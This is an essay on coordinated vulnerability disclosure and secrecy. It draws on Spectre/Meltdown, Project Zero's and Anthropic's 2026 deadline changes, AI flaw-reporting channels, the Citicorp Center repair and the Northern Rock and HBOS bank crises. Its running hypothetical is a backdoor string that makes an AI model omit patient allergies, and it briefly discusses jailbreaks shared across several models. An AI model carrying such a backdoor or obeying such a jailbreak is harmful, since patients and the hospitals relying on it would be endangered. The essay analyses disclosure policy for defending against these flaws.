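Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of flaws in computer processors, were under embargo for much longer. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. Wrong guesses leave traces that a malicious program could use to read other programs' data, including passwords. Project Zero reported the flaws to the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Its 90-day deadline would have expired on 30 August, but the repair needed changes to processors, operating systems, browsers and cloud services. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, lists Spectre and Meltdown among the team's rare exceptions to its deadlines. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018.

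The secret came out because Linux programmers work in public, and outsiders had noticed them rushing through a large change to how the operating system protects its memory. On 2 January the technology site The Register reported that the change was a response to a serious flaw in Intel chips. Google published the details the next day.

The embargo lasted seven months and broke six days early, so it mostly succeeded for the companies inside it. But smaller cloud providers that were left out could not start work until the flaws were public, and American cybersecurity officials learned of the flaws from the news because Intel had not told them. Even with the extra time, some of Intel's first updates made computers restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January Intel asked customers to stop installing them.

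The DNS patches would also have missed a strict 90-day deadline. Counted from 19 March, the deadline would have expired on 17 June, three weeks before the vendors were ready. Each flaw was in a design that many companies shared, and with a short deadline its details would have become public while almost everyone was defenceless.

### How AI strained the deadlines in 2026

Every embargo depends on outsiders not finding the same flaw before it ends. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw before the public patch was available, working only from a rough idea of what it was about. When Willis introduced early notices in 2025, he argued that naming the product would not materially help attackers, because the notices contained no technical details. That was reasonable at the time, but an AI agent can now search a named product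 far more thoroughly than a person could. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

Project Zero changed its rule on 13 November 2026. It now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has released a patch, and will cut this to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. It no longer allows an extra 30 days for installing patches, because attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Silvanovich also writes that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. Vendors persuaded the team to shorten the deadline gradually. Some had warned that a sudden change would make them fix the flaws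 Project Zero reported before more serious ones, or give up on meeting the deadline.

Three days later Anthropic, whose Claude models find many such flaws, shortened its own deadline. For reports from 1 January 2027, vendors will get 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) adds that the company will aim to call in an outside coordinator if a vendor hasn't replied after 15 days, down from 30. Project Zero uses one deadline for all flaws. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity has no bearing on whether attackers will find it. She is right about that, but vendors that can't fix everything at once have to choose what to fix first, and Anthropic's deadlines at least encourage them to start with the dangerous flaws.

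Anthropic makes an exception for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure, and will agree on a schedule with the vendor. A power company may need to plan an outage before it can update a controller, so it needs longer. But attackers can rediscover the flaw just as quickly there as elsewhere, so the extra months are safe only if operators can protect themselves another way while they wait.

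Vendors also need enough staff to meet shorter deadlines. By late May 2026 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who had patched 75, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Many of the reports were still within their 90 days, and some repairs probably went uncounted, but Anthropic also blamed an overloaded system. In June VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, noticed that 10 findings had passed Anthropic's deadline without publication and that another 168 would reach it within 30 days. In November Anthropic said that some serious flaws were still unpublished after more than 90 days, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

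Anthropic's leniency protected people who used the unrepaired software, but it also showed maintainers that the deadline could slip. Many of these maintainers are like the vendor in the invented example above for whom each day saved costs $20,000, so a stricter deadline would do little for their users. More help with repairs would be useful, and Anthropic says it tries to send a patch or a temporary protection with each report. OpenAI has published a five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds, drawn from work on the programming language PHP. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that the plan lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

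The public record of software flaws has also fallen behind. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the main US database moved 29,000 backlogged entries to a "Not Scheduled" category in May. An operator that relies on the database to decide what to patch may never see a full assessment of those flaws.

### Reporting channels for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and many co-authors, proposed adapting coordinated disclosure to AI. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about safety as well as security, and promise not to sue people who tested their models in good faith. A shared centre would pass each report to every developer whose models had the same flaw, as CERT did for DNS.

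A year later, the FLARE-AI study shows how little of this existed. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT. Three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, nine allowed them to publish, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on one from MITRE, an American research organisation.

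The forms also left out facts that determine how urgent a report is. Only CERT and Google asked whether the person reporting had published the flaw or was about to. Most forms recorded only the model's name, although a model such as Claude comes in several versions and is available through Anthropic's website, its programming interface and other companies' products. A developer that doesn't know which version or service failed may test the wrong one and find nothing.

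FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre and colleagues built in response, requires six answers and can send one report to any developers, agencies and databases the reporter selects. It keeps no central copy by default, since a store of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target. The team tested prototypes with researchers who had found real flaws, but had not yet measured whether the tool gets more flaws reported or speeds up repairs. The tool also doesn't send reports to operators, so a hospital would still depend on the developer, or whoever sold it the software, to pass the warning on.

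### What does not carry over

Most software flaws behave the same way every time, so a vendor can reproduce them by following a report, but a flaw in an AI model may appear only occasionally. If a string made a model omit allergies in 2% of summaries, a developer that tried it 50 times would have a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no omission, and might dismiss an accurate report. A useful report therefore needs to include the number of trials and failures and the exact version and settings.

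A deadline also assumes that people can agree on when the vendor has repaired the flaw. This was already hard for ordinary software, and under its new rule Project Zero publishes without waiting for agreement. The DNS patch left the flaw in place but made a correct guess about 16,000 times less likely, and engineers could calculate that figure before they released the patch. An AI developer can rely only on trials, so at day 90 it may not know whether the model is safe.

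AI developers do have two advantages. A fix to a model that the developer hosts reaches every operator at once, so half of them need not still be vulnerable a month later. Attackers also can't download the fixed model and compare it with the old one, as they can with a software patch, although they can try old attacks on it to see which ones no longer work. Neither advantage applies to models whose weights anyone can download, and operators that have kept an older version of a hosted model would still have to switch.

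Flaws that affect several developers are the hardest to fit into the procedure. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. The DNS vendors were also competitors, but one change worked for all of them and they could release it on the same day. If a jailbreak works on six companies' models, each company needs its own filter or retraining and will finish at a different time. Attackers may learn from the first visible repair what to try on the other five, but waiting for the slowest developer gives them more time to find the jailbreak themselves.

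The DNS group told vendors months in advance and let operators find out with everyone else. That made sense because operators could do little before the patch existed. But a hospital that hears about a flawed AI model before a fix exists can stop using it for prescribing, or have a pharmacist check every summary for allergies. Operators of AI models can therefore make much better use of an early warning than DNS administrators could, and telling them should not have to wait until publication.

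## Citicorp Center: a dangerous building repaired in secret

Embargoes on software flaws exist because publishing them helps attackers. In 1978, a group of engineers, bankers and officials in New York kept a flaw secret even though no attacker could have used it. The structural engineer William LeMessurier had concluded that Citicorp Center, a 59-storey bank headquarters opened the year before, could fall in a strong storm. Welders strengthened it at night over about two months, while the people in and around it knew nothing of the danger. Nobody was hurt, and after the story came out, teachers of engineering ethics held LeMessurier up as a model. The case should therefore be among the easiest in which to defend quiet repair.

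### A tower on four stilts

A church on one corner of the site insisted on staying, so LeMessurier stood the tower on four 114-foot columns, one in the middle of each side. Diagonal braces carried the load from the corners to the columns. His design called for welded joints in the braces, but the steel contractor offered to save Citicorp $250,000 by using bolts instead, and LeMessurier's New York office agreed. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the *New Yorker* article that made the case public, reports that LeMessurier learned of the change only in May 1978. One of his former partners disputes this and says they discussed the change at the time.

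Two students then asked about the building. Lee DeCarolis phoned LeMessurier about the position of the columns, but writes in *Citicorp Building* that he never suggested anything was wrong. Diane Hartley, at Princeton, calculated that wind striking a corner, which pushes on two sides at once, caused 42% more stress than wind striking one side. An engineer at LeMessurier's firm persuaded her that she was mistaken. It is not clear whether her question reached LeMessurier, but in June he did the calculation himself and found that corner winds increased the strain in half the braces by 40%.

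The force on the bolts increased by 160%. Wind pulls on a joint while the building's weight presses it together, so the bolts have to hold only the difference. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts hold 25. If the wind's pull rises to 140, they have to hold 65.

LeMessurier found a second mistake. Vardaro (2016), in *LeMessurier Stands Tall*, explains that the engineering standard for columns let designers count on only three-quarters of the weight, but the firm had not classed the braces as columns, so it counted all of the weight. In the example, the standard would have required bolts able to hold 84 (140 − 56), more than three times the 25 the designers had allowed for. Holland (2025), in *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse*, gives a similar ratio, with four bolts in each joint where LeMessurier thought there should have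 been 14.

LeMessurier compared wind-tunnel results with the city's weather records and concluded that a storm strong enough to break the weakest joint, on the 30th floor, and bring down the tower would occur about once every 16 years. The building had a tuned mass damper, a 400-ton concrete block that slid on oil to counter the building's sway. With the damper working, a storm strong enough to bring down the tower would occur once every 55 years. But the damper needed electricity, and a storm could cut the power.

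### Who knew about it

On Monday 31 July, LeMessurier told the architect's lawyer about the flaw, and the lawyer advised him to speak to his insurers before speaking to Citicorp. The insurers' lawyers called in Leslie Robertson, an engineer who had worked on the World Trade Center. By Wednesday, LeMessurier and the architect had told Citicorp's chairman, Walter Wriston. The Red Cross learned of the flaw on 7 August, and the acting building commissioner and nine other senior city officials learned of it the next day. The police and the mayor's emergency office joined the planning.

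Nobody told the tower's occupants or its neighbours. Marani (2025), in *‘The Great Miscalculation’ Offers a Riveting Account of a Would-Be Crisis*, notes that the planners did not tell even the church, whose new building stood under one corner of the tower.

Citicorp issued a press release about the welding on the morning of 8 August. It said that the tower's engineers had recommended stronger connections and "have assured us that there is no danger". The building commissioner told reporters that the work was a sensible response to new weather data. LeMessurier had supplied this excuse after hearing in passing that high winds might be slightly more likely than the original tests assumed. The next day a *New York Times* reporter tried to reach him. When LeMessurier called back, he got a recording because a strike had shut the city's major newspapers. Most of them did not publish again until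 the repairs were over.

### The repair and the storm watch

Each evening, carpenters opened the walls and built plywood enclosures around the joints. From 8 p.m. to 4 a.m., welders fixed steel plates two inches thick over the bolts, and cleaners removed the mess before the office staff arrived. There were more than 200 joints, and LeMessurier had the welders do the most dangerous ones first. Forecasters sent wind predictions four times a day, gauges measured the strain in the steel, and emergency generators were ready to power the damper. The Red Cross estimated that a collapse could kill 200,000 people, and the police planned to clear the tower and the surrounding blocks if high winds threatened.

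Before dawn on 1 September, Hurricane Ella was off North Carolina and heading for New York. LeMessurier told the bank that the worst joints were finished and that, with the damper running, the tower could withstand a 200-year storm. Ella turned out to sea. When the welding ended in October, the tower could withstand a 700-year storm without the damper.

### The argument for silence

In a 1995 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), LeMessurier said that "white lies at this point are entirely moral", since the public had no need to be terrified. The widely used teaching account by Whitbeck and Plosky (2006), in *William LeMessurier*, treats the secrecy mostly as a way to avoid panic. The full defence has four premises:

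1. The repair was quick, so people were in danger only briefly.
2. Forecasters would see a dangerous storm coming in time for an evacuation.
3. City officials knew the truth and were overseeing the work.
4. Telling the public would have caused panic without making anyone safer.

Kremer attacks the secrecy on several grounds in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case* (2002). The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers had already ruled on a hypothetical case very like Citicorp in *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy*. The board praised the engineer for promptly reporting the flaw to his client and designing a repair, but found it unethical for him to go along with the secrecy.

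The worst joints were safe about three weeks after welding began. If a whole year's risk was concentrated between August and October, the chance of collapse in those three weeks was roughly 1 in 70 without the damper, or 1 in 240 with it, and it decreased as the work went on. That is a high risk to impose on office workers without asking them. The engineers' board objected that the repairs would take months, and that only an untested evacuation plan would protect people in the meantime.

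The need to act quickly also cannot excuse the silence after October 1978, because the tower was safe by then. Other engineers could have used the news to check their own buildings. Kremer found that LeMessurier still left out the crisis when he discussed Citicorp at an engineering conference in April 1995. LeMessurier also told his MIT audience that he knew of another tall building likely to collapse, but declined to name it.

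Hurricanes usually give hours or days of warning, but Robertson worried more about a tornado, which might give almost none. He also refused to rely on the damper, because nobody had shown that it worked as a safety device. The strain gauges failed at one point because somebody had cut their wires, apparently angry that the installers had not hired union electricians. LeMessurier later wrote that a collapse would have come "suddenly, without warning". By Kremer's count, the evacuation plan covered 156 city blocks, and the people in them did not know about it.

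City officials did oversee the repair, and Robertson provided a serious independent check. He insisted on re-examining the whole structure and had extra bracing installed. But officials also helped to mislead the public. Kremer quotes the building commissioner telling the *Daily News* that winds of up to 150 miles an hour could break bolts, while Vardaro puts the dangerous speed for corner winds at 70. Officials who have joined in a cover story can still supervise repairs, but they are badly placed to decide whether the public should hear the truth. The board held that the city engineer in its hypothetical case had acted unethically too.

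Nobody knows whether New Yorkers would have panicked. The board considered panic a legitimate worry, but thought a careful announcement, prepared with professional advice, could have avoided it. Kremer calls the secrecy paternalistic because it kept people from deciding for themselves. Office workers who knew of the danger could have stayed at home on windy days, and neighbours could have planned where to go. Regulators who secretly support a weak bank have a better argument, because panic can cause a bank to fail but couldn't have caused the tower to collapse. Citicorp was also a poor judge of how the public would react, because it had a commercial interest in keeping its new headquarters free of scandal.

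Even if all four premises were true, they would justify silence but not a statement that there was no danger. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It* reports that LeMessurier helped mislead the engineering press as well. Citicorp had to explain the welding, but it could have announced that engineers had found the building was vulnerable to high winds, were repairing it, and would close it if a storm approached.

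Arthur Nusbaum, who managed the repair work, made a different point in LeMessurier's favour. If people punished an engineer who had admitted his own mistake, he asked, "why should anybody ever talk?" This is a good reason to be lenient with people who report their own errors, but leniency doesn't require hiding those errors from the public.

### How great was the danger?

LeMessurier later wrote that the unrepaired tower had a 100% chance of collapsing by the end of the century, but his own figures give a lower chance. Over 22 years, the chance of at least one 16-year storm is 1 − (15/16)^22, or about 76%, and the chance of at least one 55-year storm is about 33%.

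Later research casts doubt on the figures. Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) used modern wind-tunnel data to analyse a similar tower in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*. They found that winds striking a corner put about a quarter less demand on the tower's diagonal braces than winds striking one side. The team had neither Citicorp's full blueprints nor its original wind data, and modelled a tower standing in the open instead of among other skyscrapers.

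In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh then examined the original wind-tunnel results and a lecture by LeMessurier. He thinks LeMessurier treated a corner wind as two full-strength winds hitting neighbouring sides at once. The peaks on the two sides do not coincide, so adding them overstates the strain. Computers in 1978 could not follow the changing forces on every brace, but Duthinh argues in *Blown Away*, his account for the US standards agency NIST, that even the 1970s measurements should have shown that corner winds were the lesser problem.

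Duthinh concludes that the strengthening was unnecessary if the tower was safely designed for winds from one side, but it may not have been. In the earlier example, the standard required bolts that could hold 44 (100 − 56) in an ordinary side wind, and the designers had allowed for 25. The standard includes a safety margin, so falling short of it doesn't mean the tower would have collapsed. The danger was probably smaller than LeMessurier believed, but the research does not give a corrected figure, and strengthening the joints may still have been right.

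He had to act on what he knew, and the wind-tunnel experts had confirmed his fears. But his estimate contained an error, so a public alarm in August 1978 might have frightened much of midtown Manhattan over a danger that was smaller than he thought. This is a reason to have a few outside experts check the figures before a wider announcement. However, keeping the analysis secret for 17 years also kept other engineers from finding the error.

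### Would a flawed AI model meet the conditions?

Keeping a danger secret from the people at risk is defensible only under narrow conditions. The repair must be quick and verifiable. There must be enough warning before any harm for people to get out of the way. Someone independent of the owner must know the facts and have the power to overrule the owner. The information must be of little use to the people at risk, or releasing it must add to the danger. Nobody may give false assurances, and the secrecy must end once the repair is complete. Citicorp's repair was almost quick enough, but the company gave false assurances and kept the secret long after the danger had passed.

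The engineer with the allergy string could act faster than LeMessurier did, since her company could block the string within hours. But she would find it harder to verify the fix, because LeMessurier could calculate how much each new plate strengthened the tower, while she can only run trials and count the results.

She could do little to give a hospital advance warning, because nobody can forecast when someone will put the string in a referral letter. A misaligned model might give no warning either.

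She has a better reason not to publish than Citicorp had, because publishing the string would help attackers, whereas announcing the building's flaw could not have made a storm more likely. But this only justifies withholding the string from the public. If she told hospitals about the missing allergies, they could start checking summaries without knowing the string, and patients could look for their own allergies on the page. Saying nothing to the hospitals would therefore fail the test even if the repair took only a week.

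Her company also couldn't count on keeping the secret as long as Citicorp did. Citicorp was repairing only one building, yet a *Times* reporter began asking about it within about a day of the press release, and a strike ended his inquiries. A repair affecting two thousand hospitals would give many more people a reason to ask questions. Once the repair is done, the company should publish what it learned so that rivals can check their own models for the same backdoor.

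## Northern Rock and HBOS: when disclosure starts a run

A bank, unlike Citicorp's tower, can collapse because people panic. It lends most of its customers' money for years but promises to return it on demand, so even a sound bank can fail if enough customers ask for their money at once. In September 2007 the public learned that Northern Rock was receiving emergency support, and a run began the next morning. In October 2008 the Bank of England supported two much larger banks, including HBOS, and told almost nobody for more than a year.

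### Northern Rock, September 2007

Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, had grown quickly by borrowing from other banks and investors as well as from savers. In August 2007, losses on American mortgages made banks wary of lending to each other, and Northern Rock began to run short of cash. It asked for help from the Bank of England, which, as *lender of last resort*, lends to solvent banks that can't raise cash elsewhere.

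The authorities intended to announce the loan. Plenderleith (2012), in *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance*, explains that Northern Rock had made public statements about its funding, so keeping the loan secret might have illegally misled investors. But the BBC reported the loan at 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September, before the two sides had finished negotiating. They settled the terms overnight and announced them at 7 am on Friday. According to the Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, long queues formed outside branches that day, and the website later collapsed. It was the first run by ordinary savers on a British bank since Victorian times.

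Savers withdrew about £4.6 billion, a fifth of their deposits, over three days, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). On Monday 17 September the Treasury promised to guarantee their money. The queues disappeared, but savers took out another £4.4 billion by the end of the month. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

Officials meant the loan to reassure people, but savers learned from it that the bank was in trouble and got no promise that their money was safe. Under the deposit insurance of the time, many stood to lose part of their savings if the bank closed, so joining the queue was sensible. The Treasury Committee thought the authorities should have announced the loan within hours of deciding on it, instead of days, and criticised them for not planning the guarantee in advance. If savers had heard about the loan and the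 guarantee together, most of them would have had little reason to queue.

### The secret loans to HBOS and RBS

A year later the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and banks everywhere struggled to borrow. HBOS, which owned Halifax and Bank of Scotland, had agreed to a takeover by its rival Lloyds. On Saturday 27 September 2008, HBOS warned Lloyds' chairman that it might not be able to open on Monday. It opened, and on 1 October the Bank of England began lending to it in secret. The Bank of England began lending secretly to Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) on 7 October.

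RBS's borrowing peaked at £36.6 billion on 17 October, as The Independent's *Revealed* reported when the news came out. HBOS's peaked at £25.4 billion on 13 November. Combined borrowing also peaked on 17 October, at £61.6 billion according to the Bank's 2009 statement (quoted by HousingWire) and £61.5 billion according to Plenderleith. The Treasury agreed to cover losses on £18 billion of the lending, according to a later National Audit Office report (2009), but the Bank itself carried the risk on £50.9 billion on the peak day. Both banks had repaid everything by 16 January 2009, and the public sector made about £175 million.

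To keep its loans to the two banks secret, the Bank lent them short-term government debt instead of cash. This kept the loans out of the weekly balance sheet that analysts were studying. Other banks had been getting the same kind of debt through a public scheme since April, so traders could not tell the secret loans from the rest. The markets were also in such disorder that two more struggling banks didn't stand out. Plenderleith doubts that the Bank could count on hiding loans this well again.

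The Bank disclosed the loans on 24 November 2009. Plenderleith, a former executive director of the Bank, reviewed the lending for the Bank's governing body, the Court. He concluded that the Bank had been right to keep the loans secret because markets were fragile and the news about Northern Rock had been so damaging. He also thought it reasonable to wait until the two banks had a credible future without the loans and the financial system could absorb the news. Markets barely reacted to the announcement, which he took as support for the Bank's judgement.

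That reaction shows that disclosure was safe by November 2009, though an earlier date might also have been safe. Plenderleith adds that nobody he interviewed thought the secrecy was wrong. But many of them had taken part in the rescue, so their agreement is weak evidence that the secrecy was justified.

The loans had little oversight. The Chancellor, Alistair Darling, authorised them, but most members of the Court did not know about them. By convention, a British minister who takes on a large liability that must stay confidential privately tells the chairs of two parliamentary committees, but Darling told neither. The Treasury Committee accepted the need for secrecy but found that the Treasury had broken its own guidelines, according to UK Parliament's *Treasury breached own guidelines on Bank guarantee, MPs say* (2010). The committee said that somebody should have briefed the chairs orally,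 which would have left no document to leak. The Public Accounts Committee also objected, in UK Parliament's *Report on maintaining stability across the banking system released* (2010).

The Treasury has since agreed to brief both chairs at the time of any such loan that it indemnifies. The Chancellor and the Bank's governor must then consider every three months whether they can disclose the loan. A developer that keeps a flaw secret could likewise tell a named outsider at the start and set dates on which someone must justify continued secrecy.

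### The shareholders who voted without knowing

On 19 November 2008, Lloyds' shareholders voted to buy HBOS, whose secret borrowing had peaked six days earlier, with 96% of votes cast in favour. Lloyds had sent them a 289-page circular that described how HBOS managed its cash in difficult periods, but mentioned neither the Bank of England's emergency loans nor a £10 billion facility that Lloyds itself had given HBOS.

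About 5,800 shareholders later sued Lloyds' chairman and four other directors for about £385 million. Gatehouse Chambers' *We were mugged* quotes their barrister's complaint that shareholders had "been kept in the dark". The judge partly agreed. In his summary, *Sharp and Others v Blank and Others* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2019), he held that the circular should have revealed both facilities, in wording that would not set off damaging speculation. But he dismissed the claim because shareholders would probably have approved the takeover anyway.

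He also doubted that disclosure would have caused a run like Northern Rock's. Investors already knew that HBOS was in difficulty, and the takeover offered it a visible rescue. Lloyds would have chosen the wording and timing, whereas the Northern Rock news leaked. By then the Bank of England had also made clear that it would lend whatever was necessary. When the press reported the £10 billion facility soon after the circular appeared, neither bank's share price moved much.

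The leak is weaker evidence than the judge thought. It concerned a loan from HBOS's future owner, which is less alarming than emergency support from a central bank. Also, savers and lenders start bank runs, not shareholders, and the judge accepted that lenders would have reacted badly at first.

The judge and Plenderleith disagree less than they seem to, because they were considering different dates. On 1 October 2008 the government had not yet announced a general rescue, and news of the loans could easily have caused HBOS to collapse. By the time the circular went out, the government had announced plans for £17 billion of new capital for Lloyds and HBOS. So secrecy was probably justified for the first two weeks but much harder to defend by the time of the vote. Under the new rule, the first quarterly discussion would have come around New Year, after the shareholders had voted.

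A developer that fixes a flaw quietly may have customers in the same position as those shareholders. One hospital may be about to sign a five-year contract for the model, and another may be about to dismiss the staff who could do the work without it. Both hospitals need to know about the flaw before they commit, even if the developer has good reason not to tell anyone else yet.

### Why patient depositors join a run

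Economists usually explain runs with a model that Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) gives a numerical example. A hundred people each put $1 into a bank, which invests the $100 in a project. The project doubles the money if the bank waits until the end, but any part the bank sells early returns only what went in. One depositor in four will need the money early, and nobody knows in advance who.

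People who invested on their own would get $1 if they had to sell early and $2 if they could wait. The bank offers $1.28 early or about $1.81 at the end. Cautious people prefer the bank's offer because it protects them if they need the money early. The bank can afford it if only the 25 people who need their money early withdraw early. It pays them $32 in total, and the remaining $68 doubles to $136. The other 75 people wait because they each get $1.81 instead of $1.28.

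If *n* people withdraw early, the bank has 100 − 1.28*n* left, which doubles. Each person who waits therefore gets

2 × (100 − 1.28*n*) / (100 − *n*).

Waiting is better than withdrawing only if this is more than 1.28. Multiplying out gives 200 − 2.56*n* > 128 − 1.28*n*, so *n* must be less than 56.25. A depositor who doesn't need her money should withdraw as soon as she expects more than 56.25% of depositors to withdraw.

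| People who withdraw early | What each person who waits receives |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 78 | $0.01 |
| 79 or more | Nothing, and the bank can't pay everyone in the queue |

The bank runs out of money once about 78% of depositors withdraw (100 ÷ 1.28 = 78.125). Depositors' expectations are self-fulfilling. If everyone expects only 25 withdrawals, only 25 people withdraw, but if everyone expects everyone else to withdraw, each person should try to withdraw first, and the bank fails even though its project was good.

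Small doubts do not start a run, because a depositor who doesn't need the money yet and expects 27 withdrawals instead of 25 still does better by waiting. A run requires a signal that nearly everyone sees and knows others have seen. A newspaper story can start one even if many readers know it is false, since they may think others believe it. The BBC's report on Northern Rock was such a signal. If only a few depositors had heard the same news privately, they would not have known whether anyone else would act on it.

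The bank is vulnerable to a run because it pays $1.28 to people who withdraw early, when the asset behind each deposit fetches only $1. If it paid $1, those who waited would get $2 however many people withdrew early, so nobody would have a reason to rush. But then the bank would no longer protect people who need their money early, which was the reason for using it.

Diamond describes two remedies. The bank can announce that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals. Everyone who waits is then sure of $1.81, so no run starts and the bank never has to stop paying. This works badly if the number of people who really need their money varies, because in a year when 35 people need it, ten of them can't get it. The other remedy is a government guarantee. Depositors believe it because a government can raise taxes to pay them, and if they believe it, the government pays nothing.

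Either remedy has to be in place before the news, and there is now much less time to arrange one afterwards. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Most of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, and many of its customers knew each other and exchanged warnings online. On 9 March they withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of the bank's deposits, and by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked for about $100 billion more. The US government guaranteed all the deposits two days later. Northern Rock took three days to lose a smaller share of its deposits, partly because savers had to queue, and the Treasury used that time to arrange a guarantee.

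### When disclosure calms people

News about weak banks doesn't always cause a run. In early 2009 investors distrusted all the big American banks because nobody knew which had the worst losses. Regulators tested the 19 largest against a deep recession and published the results for each one in May. Ten of them needed new capital, about $75 billion in total. The Treasury had already promised to provide whatever the banks could not raise from private investors, so when the public learned the size of the shortfall, it already knew who would cover it. No run followed, and the banks raised most of the money privately. Share prices had started to recover two months earlier, so the tests were not the only reason confidence returned.

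*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) models a government's choice of how much to reveal about its banks. If it says nothing, investors can't tell good banks from bad ones and may refuse to deal with any of them, but publishing bad results may start a run on the weak ones. Public money makes a run less damaging, so a government with enough of it can reveal more. That fits both the American tests and Northern Rock, where the bad news came three days before the money for savers. Knowledge at Wharton's *Avoiding the Slippery Slope toward a Bank Run* describes the same dilemma for later tests, since regulators can't use them to discipline banks without publishing something.

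*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) shows that it can be best for a regulator to reveal everything, nothing or something in between. In an invented example, four banks have assets worth 120, 110, 80 and 50, and each has to raise 100 by selling them. Buyers who can't tell the banks apart will pay only the average, 90, so all four fail. If the regulator publishes every value, the two strongest banks survive. If it reveals only which bank is weakest, buyers will pay about 103, the average for the other three, and all three survive.

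If the weakest bank's assets were worth 90 instead of 50, the average for all four would be 100, and the regulator could save every bank by saying nothing. In an earlier version of their paper, Goldstein and Leitner found more generally that silence is best in normal times and partial disclosure is best in bad times. Full disclosure does harm here because it stops strong banks from subsidizing weak ones.

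This argument for partial disclosure does not apply to AI models. A buyer who pays 103 for assets worth 80 can make up the loss on the other two purchases. A hospital that uses a flawed model gains nothing from the sound models at other hospitals, and its patients bear the harm. A regulator that knows which of three models is flawed therefore has no similar reason to describe all three as acceptable.

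### Ten hospitals and a backup for four

A hospital that stops using a model takes nothing from the hospitals that keep it, because they aren't drawing on a shared pool of money. With fewer users, the model may even respond faster. In the ordinary case, then, operators have no reason to rush to leave before others do, and fear of a run is a poor excuse for not telling them about the flaw.

This changes if they share a fallback, such as a rival model with limited computing capacity, a small team of engineers who can connect hospitals to that model, or the pharmacists a staffing agency can send.

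Suppose ten hospitals use one model and the only tested backup can serve four of them. A rumour spreads that the model has a flaw. The rumour is false, but each hospital thinks there is a one in four chance that the developer will withdraw the model this month anyway. Staying on the working model causes no harm. Switching to the backup causes 2 units of harm, from mistakes while staff learn the new system, and losing the model without a backup causes 10. These figures are invented.

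If nobody moves early and the developer then withdraws the model, each hospital has a 40% chance of a place on the backup. The expected harm from waiting is ¼ × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10), or 1.7 units, which is less than the 2 from moving now. But each hospital that moves early takes a place, leaving fewer for the others.

| Hospitals that have already moved | Expected harm from waiting, if the rest stay | Harm from moving now |
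|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.21 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.50 | No places left |

Once three hospitals have moved, the next should take the last place. A hospital that expects four others to move should try to move first, even if it knows the rumour is false. As in Diamond's bank, expecting either calm or panic can bring it about.

If all ten hospitals stay calm, their total expected harm is 17. If they rush, four suffer 2 each and six face an expected 2.5 each, for a total of 23. The rush also gives the places to the fastest hospitals, which may be those with the best IT departments, and the hospital with the largest intensive care unit may get none.

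Suppose instead that the hospitals and the backup's supplier had divided the capacity in advance, so that each hospital could send the backup 40% of its usual work. Each would use it for its most dangerous tasks, such as prescribing. If those tasks account for 80% of the harm from losing the model, withdrawing the model causes each hospital 0.8 units of harm from switching and 2 from the work that has no backup. The total is 2.8, compared with an average of 6.8 when four hospitals get all the backup they need and six get none. The expected harm from waiting falls from 1.7 to 0.7, with no increase in backup capacity. Hospitals also no longer gain anything by moving early, because their shares are reserved.

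The promise has to be credible, just as a bank's promise to stop paying after 25 withdrawals has to be. A supplier with more customers than capacity will be tempted to serve whoever pays most, so the hospitals would need contracts for reserved capacity and would have to test the connection in advance. The benefit shrinks if the dangerous work is much more than 40% of the total.

A government could not easily create such a guarantee in a crisis. The Treasury needed only a weekend to promise money to Northern Rock's savers, but training pharmacists or connecting two thousand hospitals to a new model would take longer. Similarly, officials rejected an immediate wind-down of Northern Rock partly because the bank had no system for carrying it out. It closed accounts by hand, and it estimated that repaying all its savers would take as long as 10 to 12 weeks, with errors in a quarter of cases.

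### When the flaw is real

One important difference from a bank run is that restoring hospitals' confidence in an AI system does not remove a backdoor from it. In Diamond's model, nothing is wrong with the project, so the danger disappears when depositors regain confidence.

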